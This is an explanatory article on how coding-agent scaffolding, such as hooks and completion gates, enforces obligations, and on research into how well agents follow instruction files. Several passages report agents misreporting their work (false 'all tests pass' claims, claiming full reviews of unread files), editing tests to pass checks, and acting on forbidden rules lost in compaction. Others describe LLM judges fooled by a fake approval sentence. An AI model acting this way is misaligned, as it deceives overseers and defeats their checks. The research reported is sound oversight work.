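# Dividing work between deterministic scaffolding and the model in agent systems

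## What surrounds the model in an agent, and what can code guarantee?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as reading a file or running a command. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next one. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work this way on a developer's own files. According to Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a model by itself has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops.

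An agent's builder must divide duties between the model and the software around it. Some of these duties are obligations, which are rules that require or forbid something whenever a certain condition arises. For example, an obligation might be that the tests must run before the agent finishes. The builder can state this rule in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it, or write code that runs the tests regardless of what the model produces. The choice affects how reliably the agent meets the obligation, and at what cost. It also affects how to interpret the agent's test scores, since a score measures the model and its software together.

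"Scaffolding" here means all the software around the model, including prompts, tools, loop and checks. Engineers also call this software the harness, though some give the two words separate meanings. In the narrow usage that Hugging Face records, scaffolding is what the model works from (its instructions, its tool descriptions and the format of its replies), and the harness is the program that calls the model, handles its requests and decides when to stop. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) find that this split does not hold in practice, because the running program keeps reassembling the instructions and tools. They use "harness" for the whole layer. "Harness" can also mean a program that gives an agent benchmark tasks and marks the results. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) distinguishes this sense from the others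 because such a program measures the agent's work from outside, while the agent's own scaffolding acts during the work.

### The agent loop

Suppose that a JavaScript repository contains a function for reading dates, and that the function takes 03/04/2026 for 4 March where the project means 3 April. A developer asks a coding agent to repair it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how OpenAI's agent handles a request. Applied to the date bug, the steps run like this:

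1. The scaffolding assembles a prompt. In Codex it holds general instructions for the model, definitions of the tools that the model may request, a description of the permissions in force, any instructions from the user or the project, the current directory and, last, the developer's request.
2. The scaffolding sends the prompt to the model, which generates a reply.
3. The reply contains either a closing message for the developer or a request to use a tool. Here the model might request a run of the test suite.
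4. The scaffolding executes the request and appends the output to the prompt.
5. The scaffolding sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats. In the similar case that Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* walks through, the model goes on to read the error output, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the tests again.
6. When a reply contains no tool request, the loop ends and control returns to the developer.

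The model never accesses the repository directly. It writes a request as text, and a program carries out the request or rejects it. Code can guarantee some things about an agent because every action passes through software that somebody wrote in advance.

The scaffolding also controls what text the model sees. Bolin explains that Codex resends the whole conversation at each step, so the prompt grows with every tool call, and a single request can lead to hundreds of calls. A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step known as compaction. Claude Code does much the same, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost in the summary. A requirement stated only in the conversation can therefore be lost partway through a long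 task. Claude Code protects the rules in the project's main instruction file by rereading it from disk after each compaction, and compaction does not affect code that runs outside the conversation.

Of all the steps in the basic loop, stopping depends most on the model. The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool request, whether or not the date function works. Anthropic writes in its Claude Code glossary that when an agent has no check to run, "the only thing deciding the agent is finished is the agent itself." Builders commonly limit the number of cycles, which caps the cost of a run but doesn't show whether the repair worked.

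A production agent has much more scaffolding than this loop. Gertler and colleagues divide it into eight components. Planning, context, tool interfaces and persistent instructions correspond roughly to the steps above. Sandboxing limits the files, networks and processes that the agent's commands can reach, and a permission model determines which actions need a person's approval. The last two are verification, which includes record-keeping, and the mechanisms for retries, timeouts and saved checkpoints.

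### From fixed workflows to free agents

In the loop above, the model picks each step, but code can do that instead. The usual source for this distinction is Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024). It reserves "workflow" for systems in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", and "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process and use of tools.

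A workflow for the date bug might have the model name the faulty file, then have it write a patch, then run the tests, always in that order. Between steps, the builder can insert a programmatic check, or gate, on the intermediate result. Schluntz and Zhang recommended workflows for well-defined tasks, where they offer predictability, and agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. They warned that agents cost more and that their errors can compound.

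Real systems do not fall neatly into two groups. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. Agentless, at one end, is a fixed pipeline that locates a bug, generates repairs and ranks them, with no feedback from later stages to earlier ones. Seven of the 13 rely mainly on a plain loop of reasoning, action and observation. Moatless Tools runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps a branching record of partial attempts and scores them to choose which one to extend. The number of tools available to the model ranges from zero in Aider, where the user does the navigating, to 37. Eleven of the 13 combine several control structures, such as a free loop with a built-in cycle that tests each patch and returns the failures to the model.

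So a builder can give the model more freedom in some parts of an agent than in others. The model can choose how to search for a faulty line, while code determines what happens after each edit. De Macedo defines an agent harness as a system with an adaptive loop, tools that can change an environment, active management of context, and at least one control whose effect does not depend on the model's cooperation. His smallest example is a loop that reruns the repository's tests at each step and declares success only if they pass.

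### Three obligations, as sentences and as code

Suppose an agent working in the repository with the date bug must always run the tests, format the code, and log what it did. Projects usually put such rules in an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the scaffolding loads into the prompt. The alternative is a hook, a command that the scaffolding runs at a fixed point in the loop. The table shows each rule written both ways, with commands modelled on Claude Code.

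| Obligation | Sentence in the instruction file | Code in the scaffolding |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Run the tests | "Run `npm test` before you finish." | When the model produces its closing message, run `npm test`. If it fails, refuse to end the turn. |
| Format the code | "Format every file you edit with Prettier." | After each use of a file-editing tool, run `npx prettier --write` on that file. |
| Log what was done | "Record every shell command in `agent-log.txt`." | After each successful shell command, append its text to `agent-log.txt`. |

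The sentences meet the standard in Anthropic's documentation on instruction files, which recommends rules concrete enough to verify, such as "Run `npm test` before committing" rather than "Test your changes". But they still reach the model as text among other text. Anthropic describes the contents of these files as "context, not enforced configuration" and doesn't guarantee strict compliance. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) makes the same distinction: "The model choosing to run a formatter is different from the formatter running automatically." After the model edits the date function, Prettier runs only if the model generates a request to run it.

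In the right-hand column the model has no such choice. The formatting and logging hooks each need a single line of configuration. The test obligation needs a completion gate, code that refuses to let the agent finish until a condition holds, and in Claude Code a short script will do:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
if ! npm test >&2; then
  echo "Tests fail. Repair them before finishing." >&2
  exit 2
fi
```

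The developer registers the script to run whenever the model finishes responding. The script runs the test suite. If a test fails, the script prints the failures and ends with exit code 2, which makes Claude Code block the model from stopping. Claude Code gives the printed text to the model as the reason, and the loop continues. If all tests pass, the script ends normally and so does the turn.

Unlike this gate, the logging hook leaves the course of execution unchanged, so by de Macedo's criterion it is not a control mechanism. Still, code can guarantee that the log is written, which an instruction to the model cannot do. Claude Code keeps a fuller record even without a hook, since it writes every message, tool use and result to a file on the developer's machine as the session runs.

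### What "deterministic" promises

Engineers call such code deterministic. In computer science generally, the word means that the same input always yields the same output. For hooks, it means that the code runs every time its condition is met. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* explains that hooks ensure certain actions always happen "rather than relying on the LLM [large language model] to choose to run them".

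Claude Code guarantees that a hook will run, but code does not always decide the result. Some hooks put a question to a second model. In Anthropic's example of a test check at the end of a turn, the hook starts another agent with instructions to run the suite and examine the results, so a model judges whether the work passes. The script above uses the exit code of `npm test` instead.

Much also depends on how the builder defines the condition that triggers a hook. The formatting hook runs after the model uses a file-editing tool. If the model changes the same file with a shell command instead, the hook doesn't run and the file stays unformatted, even though the hook is working as specified. Anthropic suggests scanning the whole working directory once per turn to catch these changes. Similarly, the logging hook runs only after a command succeeds, so failed commands aren't logged. A hook placed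 before execution would log both successful and failed commands.

The test gate fires when the model finishes responding, which does not always mean the task is complete. The model may end its turn with a question, such as whether the project writes the day or the month first. If the suite already has a failing test for the bug, the gate will block that question and send the model back to work without an answer. If the developer interrupts the run, the gate does not fire.

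The surrounding software also limits what a completion gate can guarantee. Claude Code overrides a gate that has blocked eight times in a row with no tool call in between, so that a condition that can't be met doesn't keep the agent from ever stopping. The developer can raise that number. Anthropic also advises that the script let the model finish if the script has already sent it back once. Following that advice weakens the guarantee in the table to one compulsory test run and one compulsory second attempt, after which the agent may stop with tests still failing. On most events, if a hook's script ends with an unexpected error code, the action goes ahead unless the developer has set the script's failure to block it.

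Even a hook that always runs when it should is only as good as its rule. If a test file's irregular spacing is deliberate, the formatter will still tidy it after every edit, more reliably than a model following a written instruction would. The test gate requires `npm test` to pass, as a proxy for the date function working. If no test covers dates with the day first, the suite passed before the repair and will pass after a useless one. The model might also change a test instead of the function. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete output as one example of how controls can weaken from within. In either case, the gate runs as designed and lets the agent finish, even though 03/04/2026 still comes out as 4 March.

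## How reliably do agents follow instructions that nothing enforces?

A hook runs whenever its trigger occurs, but a sentence in an instruction file works only if the model acts on it. The compliance rate is the share of occasions on which an agent met an obligation, such as the share of tasks in which it ran `npm test` before finishing.

Most coding benchmarks score only whether the code works, and an agent can write working code while ignoring the project's rules. *OctoBench* (2026) scored task success and rule-following separately, with eight models, 217 tasks and 7,098 checklist items. It found that the models were systematically better at solving tasks than at following the rules that came with them.

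### Rules in real repositories

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, matched instruction files on GitHub with the commits that coding agents made while those files were in force. Their data covers 621 versions of instruction files and 6,541 commits from 268 repositories whose developers used GitHub Copilot, Claude Code or Codex. They used one language model to extract the instructions, and kept those that were explicit, called for a concrete action and could be checked from the changed files. A second model wrote scripts to test whether a commit complied, though it could not produce a usable script for every instruction. They ran each accepted script on every commit that touched a relevant type of file, which tested 2,053 instructions across 18,594 pairs of instruction and commit.

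On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied. They followed 54.4% of the instructions every time, 37.3% never, and only 8.3% some of the time.

Part of this split arises because many instructions applied to very few commits. The median instruction applied to three, and 26.3% of instructions applied to only one, so the rate for each of those could only be 0% or 100%. But when Voria and colleagues kept only instructions that applied to at least five commits, 86.2% still had rates at one extreme or the other.

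Errors in the scripts are harder to dismiss. One of the researchers checked 94 scripts by hand and found that 67 of them (71.3%) tested their instruction correctly. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the instruction file, such as a particular filename, as a literal requirement, which made agents look less compliant than they were. Other scripts made agents look more compliant than they were, and 62.3% of all accepted scripts reported compliance for a commit that contained nothing relevant. The researchers filtered out most such commits, but only by file type, so some undeserved passes probably remain. Both kinds of error may also exaggerate the split, because a faulty script tends to give the same wrong answer on every commit. Looking only at instructions with more commits doesn't fix that.

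The scripts also compared whole files before and after a commit without identifying which lines the agent had changed, so they could count an old violation against an agent that never touched it. The study has no comparison group of agents working without the instruction, so some of the compliance may be what agents would have done anyway.

The method can't check some of the most important instructions, such as running the linter or the tests, because a commit doesn't show whether the agent followed them. Among the testing rules that the scripts could check, mean compliance was 49.2%, compared with 63.6% for rules about implementation details. This was the only difference between categories that held up however many commits the researchers required. Copilot's compliance rate (66.0%) was higher than those of Claude Code (52.2%) and Codex (51.2%), but the projects using each agent had different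 kinds of rules, which may explain the gap.

### One rule in 16,050 functions

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with an unambiguous rule. The instruction file told the agent to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`. A program can detect the comment reliably, and without the file, agents added it to none of 1,669 functions. The experiment covered 16,050 functions from 1,650 Claude Code sessions on two TypeScript projects, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

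McMillan varied the length of the instruction file, the position of the rule within it, the number of instruction files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule. None of these had a detectable effect. Compliance was 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7% and 64.0% with files of 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines, so McMillan found no sign that the common advice to keep these files short helps, at least up to 500 lines. For length and contradiction, a Bayesian analysis favoured "no effect" by roughly ten to twenty to one. The evidence on position and number of files is weaker, and rules out only effects larger than about six percentage points.

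The task mattered much more. Compliance was 45.1% when the agent refactored a sidebar and 71.3% when it built an analytics dashboard, although both involved a similar number of functions. These are only two tasks, and they differ in many ways, so they don't show that changing old code is harder than writing new code.

Compliance also fell as a session went on. With each further function that the agent wrote, the odds of compliance were about 5.6% lower. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so this is not a drop of 5.6 percentage points per function. Suppose that compliance starts at 90%. The odds are then 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. The fifteenth function comes fourteen steps later, when the odds are

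9 × 0.944¹⁴ ≈ 4.0,

which corresponds to a probability of 4.0 ÷ 5.0, or about 80%. If compliance started at 50%, the same decline would bring it to about 31%.

The actual curve was uneven. About two-thirds of the sessions with the instruction file contained at least one omission, and in those sessions the first one typically came at the fourth function. Compliance after the first omission was still 55.0%. The pattern also depended on the task. When the agent added a login system, compliance dipped and recovered, with no overall decline. In the dashboard task, compliance fell in component files from 98% over the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth function on, but stayed high in page and layout files.

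McMillan noticed the decline while analysing the data and had not set out to test for it, so it needs independent replication. The sessions also used models that Anthropic has since replaced, and each consisted of a single prompt. Agents could fail to follow a harder rule for reasons that don't apply to a one-line comment. Still, they failed to follow a trivial rule about a third of the time, even though following it didn't detectably lower code quality.

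### How small failure rates add up

A high compliance rate per step can still mean a low one for the whole task. If an agent follows a rule in 98% of the functions it writes, and each function is independent of the others, the chance that it follows the rule in all fifty functions of a task is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. Nearly two tasks in three would contain at least one omission, even though the average task would contain only one. For a 95% chance of a task with no omissions, the agent would need to follow the rule in about 99.9% of functions.

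*StateGate* (2026) applies the same calculation to many rules at once, multiplying together the probabilities that an agent follows each one. If the highest of those probabilities is q and there are m rules, the chance of following all of them is at most qᵐ, which shrinks exponentially as m grows. The paper explicitly assumes that whether the agent follows one rule has no bearing on whether it follows the others.

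Voria and colleagues' results show how badly such a calculation can go wrong when it starts from an average. If every instruction in their study had the same 59.8% chance of success on every commit, independently of the rest, agents would always follow about 8% of the instructions that applied to five commits (0.598⁵) and never follow about 1% (0.402⁵). The combined share, 9%, would be even smaller with more commits. Voria and colleagues found that 86.2% of instructions were either always or never followed. Even allowing for faulty scripts, that is very far from what we would see if agents forgot each rule now and then at random.

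The compounded figure is therefore much too pessimistic for an instruction that the agent always follows, and too optimistic for one that it never follows, because the chance of success is then zero however short the task. If a file of twenty rules contains one that the agent never follows, the agent will never comply with the whole file, even if it always follows the other nineteen.

McMillan's sessions show the other pattern, in which the same agent followed a rule in one function and missed it in the next. Both patterns can produce the same average compliance but need different remedies.

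When an agent never follows a rule, running the agent again is unlikely to help. The developer needs to find out why: the rule may be vague, conflict with the task, or sit in a file that the scaffolding never loads. The developer can then reword the rule, move it, or replace it with code. Checking that rule once is enough to reveal the problem, but Voria and colleagues warn that testing a handful of rules gives little assurance about the others.

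Rewording a rule may do little to prevent occasional slips, because the agent already has the rule and mostly follows it. McMillan suggests hooks that repeat the rule during the session, together with linters and other automatic checks on the finished code. These checks have to cover everywhere the rule applies. If an agent misses a rule 2% of the time, a reviewer who looks at five functions has only about a one in ten chance of seeing a miss.

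An agent may also follow a rule reliably until the rule disappears from the conversation. *Governance Decay* (2026) tested this across seven model families and four ways of compacting a long conversation. Agents that had reliably refused a forbidden action carried it out once compaction dropped the rule from the summary. The remedy is to put the rule back in the conversation, though the failure could look like a random slip in the log.

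### Extra work and restraint

Compliance also depends on the content of the rule. Some open-source projects now have rules for contributions written with AI. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) gave four agents 106 issues from 49 such projects. Each issue tested one rule: to disclose the use of AI, to run certain checks before submitting, to leave a step to a person, or not to contribute AI-written code. These rules are often in a contribution guide or a separate policy file, which the scaffolding may not load.

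In 347 runs where the scaffolding did not load the relevant policy automatically, the agents opened the policy file in only 12. Of the 248 violations across the 347 runs, 242 came from agents that had never opened the file. Agents may therefore fail to follow some rules because they never see them.

Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the test, quoting the exact rule in an instruction file that the scaffolding did load. Separately, when an agent broke a rule unaided, they sent it one message naming the rule and asking for a correction. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the four agents.

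| Rule | Compliance unaided | Compliance with the rule quoted | Failed runs corrected after one message |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Leave a step to a person | 0% | Not estimated | 0–33% |
| Do not contribute | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |

Agents followed rules that required extra work much more reliably than rules that required restraint. GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks in 1 of 25 unaided runs, but in all 27 runs where it received the message. GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 runs where it was told in the message that the project banned AI contributions and was asked to withdraw. It also ran the required checks more reliably than any other agent, so a model that is better at following one kind of rule may be no better at following the other.

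The samples are small. A result of 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate as high as 11.6%, and the rule about leaving a step to a person had only nine or ten valid runs per agent. The ban on contributions also conflicts directly with the user's request to fix the issue. The zeros may therefore reflect the models putting the user's request first rather than a general inability to hold back.

However, *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar difference in rules that did not interfere with the task. As debugging conversations grew longer, compliance with prohibitions fell, while compliance with requirements held steady. Three models became less likely to follow a prohibition on bullet points, but a fourth, Gemma 4 31B, followed it every time.

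Conventions for writing code avoid both problems, since the scaffolding loads them and they don't require the agent to stop. Agents can follow these conventions very consistently, even when the conventions are wrong. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 Python projects whose instruction files had gone out of date. For example, a file might specify `print` while all the existing code used `logging`. Claude Code and Codex, running more recent models than McMillan's, followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

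Xu and Wu reversed the result by adding one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling the agents to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewriting stopped. Agents can clearly follow a rule in their instruction file most of the time, but this is only useful if the rule is right.

### Can an agent's own report be trusted?

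A developer without an automatic check might ask the agent whether it followed the rules, or rely on its final summary. Agents differ in how much they disclose in those summaries. In Xu and Wu's experiment, before they added the extra sentence, Claude Code mentioned the conflict between the file and the code in 79 of 80 runs, while Codex mentioned it in 2 of 80.

Agents' reports about their own work are sometimes false. In the contribution-rules study, some agents wrote that "all tests pass" when the log contained no matching test run. In some runs with GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent disclosed the use of AI but wrongly signed its work as Claude. These disclosures would have passed a check that only tested whether a disclosure was present.

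*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) compared agents' reports with their actions more systematically. The researchers asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, for example in a security audit, and to explain how they had scoped the review. They then used the record of tool calls to check which files each agent had read. Even one distinctive line from a file counted as reading it, but the agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

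The agent explicitly claimed a full review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, and admitted it in only 19.6%. All twelve models misled the user in more than half of their incomplete runs, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers made the tasks long and demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce this behaviour, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to all agent work.

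The figure from everyday use is lower but still substantial. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. They also classified 339 such claims that agents had admitted to after a user objected, and 69.3% of these overstated the success of the work. Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to resolve a disputed claim.

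An agent's reports about its actions are easy to check because the scaffolding can record what the agent did. Comparing the reports with the log would expose most of the false claims above. It would not catch cases where the agent describes its actions accurately but has misunderstood the task.

### When following the rules lowers the score

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested whether an instruction file can control what agents do. Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model each worked on small repositories, each with a three-step task. Each agent worked with no file, with a 278-word file of rules for a security-conscious software team, and with a neutral file of the same length. Dhuri measured the results with tests the agents could not read.

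Codex passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without a file, 100% with the neutral file, and 67.7% with the rules. In 11 of its 36 steps under the rules, it reported that the task was complete although it had passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. It also correctly reported that its own tests passed.

The cause was that Dhuri had unknowingly written two conflicting rules into the file. The first required the agent to implement exactly what each task specified. The second required any handler that can be retried to require an idempotency key, a label the sender attaches to a request so that the server can recognise a repeat and avoid, for example, charging a customer twice. Codex required a key in places where the task had not mentioned one. The hidden tests never sent a key, so many of them failed.

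Codex's reading was defensible, because the file also said to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement, but Dhuri wrote the hidden tests to a different reading. The other three agents put the task first, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Codex's score dropped because it followed one rule too strictly, and a compliance check for that rule alone would have passed its work.

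The sample is too small to show how often this would happen. Codex worked on 12 repositories, once under each condition, and its score fell in six of them. The 11 misleading reports came from only four repositories, where an error in the first step carried over into the later ones. Dhuri did all the scoring alone. The scoring was meant to be blind, but three of the 11 reports mentioned the repository's rules, which revealed their condition.

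Other evidence suggests that an agent's own tests are often a weak guide to whether it has done the task. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to software in successive stages. They finished 73.8% of the stages with their own tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, barely more than the 50.4% of all stages that did. When the previous stage had failed, the hidden-test pass rate was 24.5%. A completion gate that ran only the agent's own tests would have accepted every stage that passed them, including those that failed the hidden tests.

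Dhuri also tested whether the file would keep agents from taking forbidden actions, such as using a prohibited web address or sending an access token to a planted address. Dhuri planned to run the agents both with and without a gate that blocked the forbidden requests. But because of an error in the launch script, the gate was on in three of the four tests whenever the agent had either the rules or no file, so the results can't show whether the rules alone would have prevented these actions.

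Attempts to make a forbidden request were uncommon. Agents made one in 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, three without the file and two with it. All five runs used OpenCode with DeepSeek, which tried seven times in one of them, and the gate blocked every attempt. In the 45 comparable runs with the neutral file and no gate, a forbidden request reached the test service in 7.

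## Which obligations can code enforce, and how?

Whether code can enforce an obligation depends first on what information the check needs. A gate can block a request to a forbidden web address because the address is part of the request, but no program can verify in the same way that an agent has explained its reasoning clearly.

### What a check needs to know

| The check needs | Example of an obligation | How code can decide |
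| :- | :- | :- |
| The finished product | Every file follows the project's format. | Run the formatter in checking mode on the files. |
| An event | The agent runs the tests. | Look for the command and its exit code in the scaffolding's record. |
| The current state | The agent cancels a booking only if the fare allows it. | Look up the booking when the agent proposes to cancel it. |
| The history of earlier steps | After reading the customer database, the agent sends no email outside the company. | Keep a record across steps and consult it before each email. |
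| Meaning or intent | The agent's emails contain no personal data. | Code has no exact test, so a model or a person must judge. |

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) uses a case like the email rule to show why ordinary access control falls short. Reading the database and sending an email are each harmless, but emailing after reading may leak data. Access control can stop the agent from sending any email, but it usually ignores what the agent did earlier, so it can't forbid only the harmful sequence.

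Code can check the booking rule without a history of earlier steps, but it needs current data. A booking record that the agent fetched ten steps ago may be out of date.

The wording of a rule can also affect whether code can check it. Code can test whether every function has a comment, but not whether the comments are useful.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how common each kind of rule is, using 84 instruction files from 64 popular repositories, with a preference for AI-agent projects. Of the 2,116 statements in these files, 1,361 (64%) were rules, and the rest described the project. A check could decide 38% of the rules from the contents of files, 29% from a single event such as a command or a network connection, and 16% from several events taken together. The remaining 17% concerned only reasoning, communication or style. Language models classified the statements,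 and people reviewed a sample of 100.

By this count, code could in principle check 83% of the rules, but only 26.4% of those name every command and path that a check would need, as "Never push to main directly" does. A rule such as "Run the full test suite before committing" is incomplete because somebody first has to find out which command runs the full suite in that repository. Another 9.4% of the checkable rules depend on the task, such as a rule against updating dependencies without approval. Rules about several events are the least complete, and 95% of them need information from the repository or the task.

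### When a model has to judge

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules. The first caps the total that any recipient may receive per day, which code can enforce by adding up the transfers. The second forbids all messages once the user has withdrawn the assistant's access, which code can also enforce. The third forbids sending personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved list. Code can check whether the recipient is on the list, but whether a text contains personal data depends on its meaning, and any judge will sometimes get that wrong.

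A model acting as judge typically gives each proposed action a score, and the gate blocks actions that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets fewer violations through but causes more false blocks. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics to show that, for any given share of violations missed, there is a lowest achievable rate of false blocks. Combining judges or adding rules cannot beat that limit if they all use the same information, so lowering it requires better information.

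A judge's misses add up over a long task, just as forgotten instructions do. If a judge independently misses 5% of violations, the chance that it misses at least one of ten violations is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Ray scored 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were the goals of attacks. When he set the threshold for one judge, Gemma-2-9B, to miss at most 10% of attacks, it missed 1% but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. These rates may not carry over to a working agent, because the instructions lacked the context of a real tool call and there were few attacks to calibrate on. More generally, the agent's surroundings can influence the judge. When Ray added a short sentence claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, 8 of 11 judges missed 20 to 60 percentage points more attacks at a fixed threshold.

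When a hook calls a model as judge, the scaffolding can guarantee that the verdict takes effect, but not that it is right. For this reason, SpecHarness, the system in *Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), gives blocking power only to requirements that a qualified check can verify. It passes ambiguous and subjective requirements to the agent only as advice.

### From written instruction to working check

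Voria and colleagues had to turn instructions into scripts before they could measure compliance, and their records show how many instructions they dropped during the conversion.

| Stage | Instructions left | Share of the previous stage |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Candidate instructions found in the files | 14,902 | – |
| Stated explicitly | 10,324 | 69.3% |
| Also call for a concrete action | 8,726 | 84.5% |
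| Also checkable from the files that the agent produced | 6,552 | 75.1% |
| Received an accepted script | 4,123 | 62.9% |

At most 44.0% of the candidates were checkable from the files. The true figure is probably much lower, because the model that classified the instructions counted too many as checkable. In the sample that one researcher checked by hand, only 27.7% qualified.

Some of the accepted scripts were also incorrect. In a hand-checked sample, 71.3% were accurate. If that rate held for all 4,123 accepted scripts, about 2,900 instructions, or a fifth of the candidates, would have had a faithful script.

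The method partly explains the losses at the last two stages. A fairly small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, wrote ten scripts for each instruction and ten pairs of invented commits to test them on. The researchers accepted a script if it handled at least two pairs correctly and a second script largely agreed with it. A stronger model or a programmer could probably have written working checks for more of the instructions. The success rate varied by subject, from 75.6% for instructions on configuration to 48.5% for those on security.

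The losses at the previous stage occur because following some instructions leaves no conclusive evidence in the files, and a better script can't fix that. When Voria and colleagues required evidence in the files, the number of instructions on building and running the project fell from 767 to 189. Their example is "run the linter". A linter is a program that checks code for likely errors and breaches of style. If it finds nothing, the files don't change. If it finds a fault and the agent repairs it, the files contain the repair, but the agent could have noticed the fault without the linter. The files therefore don't establish whether the agent ran the linter.

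The scaffolding executes the linter command, so it can record when the linter ran, on which files and with what exit code. Some obligations that can't be checked from a commit are therefore easy to check while the agent works, if the builder puts the check in the scaffolding.

### Blocking a bad step and forcing a good one

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. Its decision can depend only on the steps so far, not on how the run ends, so the monitor must reject a bad run at some definite step.

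One of Schneider's example policies forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, and it starts in one that permits everything. When the program first reads a file, the monitor moves to the other state, which permits everything except sending. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor stops it.

Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties. Let P be the set of all sequences of actions that a rule permits, and let x be any sequence. The rule is a safety property if

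x ∉ P ⇒ there is an n such that x₁x₂…xₙy ∉ P for every continuation y.

In words, every run that breaks the rule contains a point after which nothing could put it right.

Some reasonable rules have no such point. Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the gate allows a payment, the money is gone and the confirmation may never come. If the gate blocks the payment, it may have stopped an agent that would have sent the confirmation. Ray requires a gate to be both sound, meaning that it never lets a violation through, and transparent, meaning that it never interferes with a run that keeps the rule. No gate can be both for this rule. Soundness alone would be trivial to achieve, since a gate that blocks everything never lets a violation through.

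Ray proves that a gate can enforce a safety property if and only if it can detect violations from its memory and the facts available to it. This applies Schneider's result to agents whose actions can't be undone and carry data such as amounts and recipients.

The rule "the agent must run the tests" is hard to enforce for the same reason as the payment rule. While the agent is still working, it can always run the tests later, so no step breaks the rule. A completion gate enforces a different rule, that the agent must not finish before it has run the tests. Code can enforce this one because finishing without a test run is a specific step that it can block.

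The new rule must also specify which test run counts. An agent could run the tests, break the code with one more edit and then finish. Zheng and colleagues take an example from a real project, where a commit is allowed only if the tests have passed since the last change to the source code. For the repository with the date bug, the gate would need to remember one fact:

| What the agent does | Tests passed since the last edit? | Result |
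| :- | :- | :- |
| Edits the date function | No | Allowed |
| Runs `npm test`, which passes | Yes | Allowed |
| Edits the function again | No | Allowed |
| Tries to finish | No | Blocked |
| Runs `npm test`, which passes | Yes | Allowed |
| Tries to finish | Yes | Allowed |

This still doesn't guarantee that the tests will run, because an agent that edits files until its budget runs out never breaks the rule. Schneider discusses a similar requirement, that a system must not deny a user access to a resource forever. No monitor can enforce that, because access might always come later. A limit on the waiting time turns the requirement into a safety property.

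Even then, a monitor may be able to detect a violation but not prevent it. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's theory by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe. For example, scaffolding can't stop time from passing, but it can detect that an hour has passed without a test run and end the session.

*Edit Automata* (Walker, Bauer and Ligatti, 2003) studies monitors that avoid some of these limits because they can also suppress a program's actions or insert new ones. Such a monitor could hold back a payment until the confirmation arrives and then release both. This would rarely suit an agent, because the model often needs the result of one action before it can propose the next.

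Inserting actions is much more useful. The completion gate shown earlier runs `npm test` itself instead of waiting for the model to request it, and the formatting hook runs Prettier. Code can guarantee a good step when it can take that step without the model. It can't correctly repair the date function itself, so it can only test the model's repair and send the model back to try again if the test fails.

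### Where in the loop a check can run

A hook that runs before a tool call can prevent the action. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* follows one such hook from start to finish:

1. The model requests the shell command `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a directory and everything in it.
2. Before executing the command, Claude Code triggers an event called `PreToolUse` and collects the hooks registered for it.
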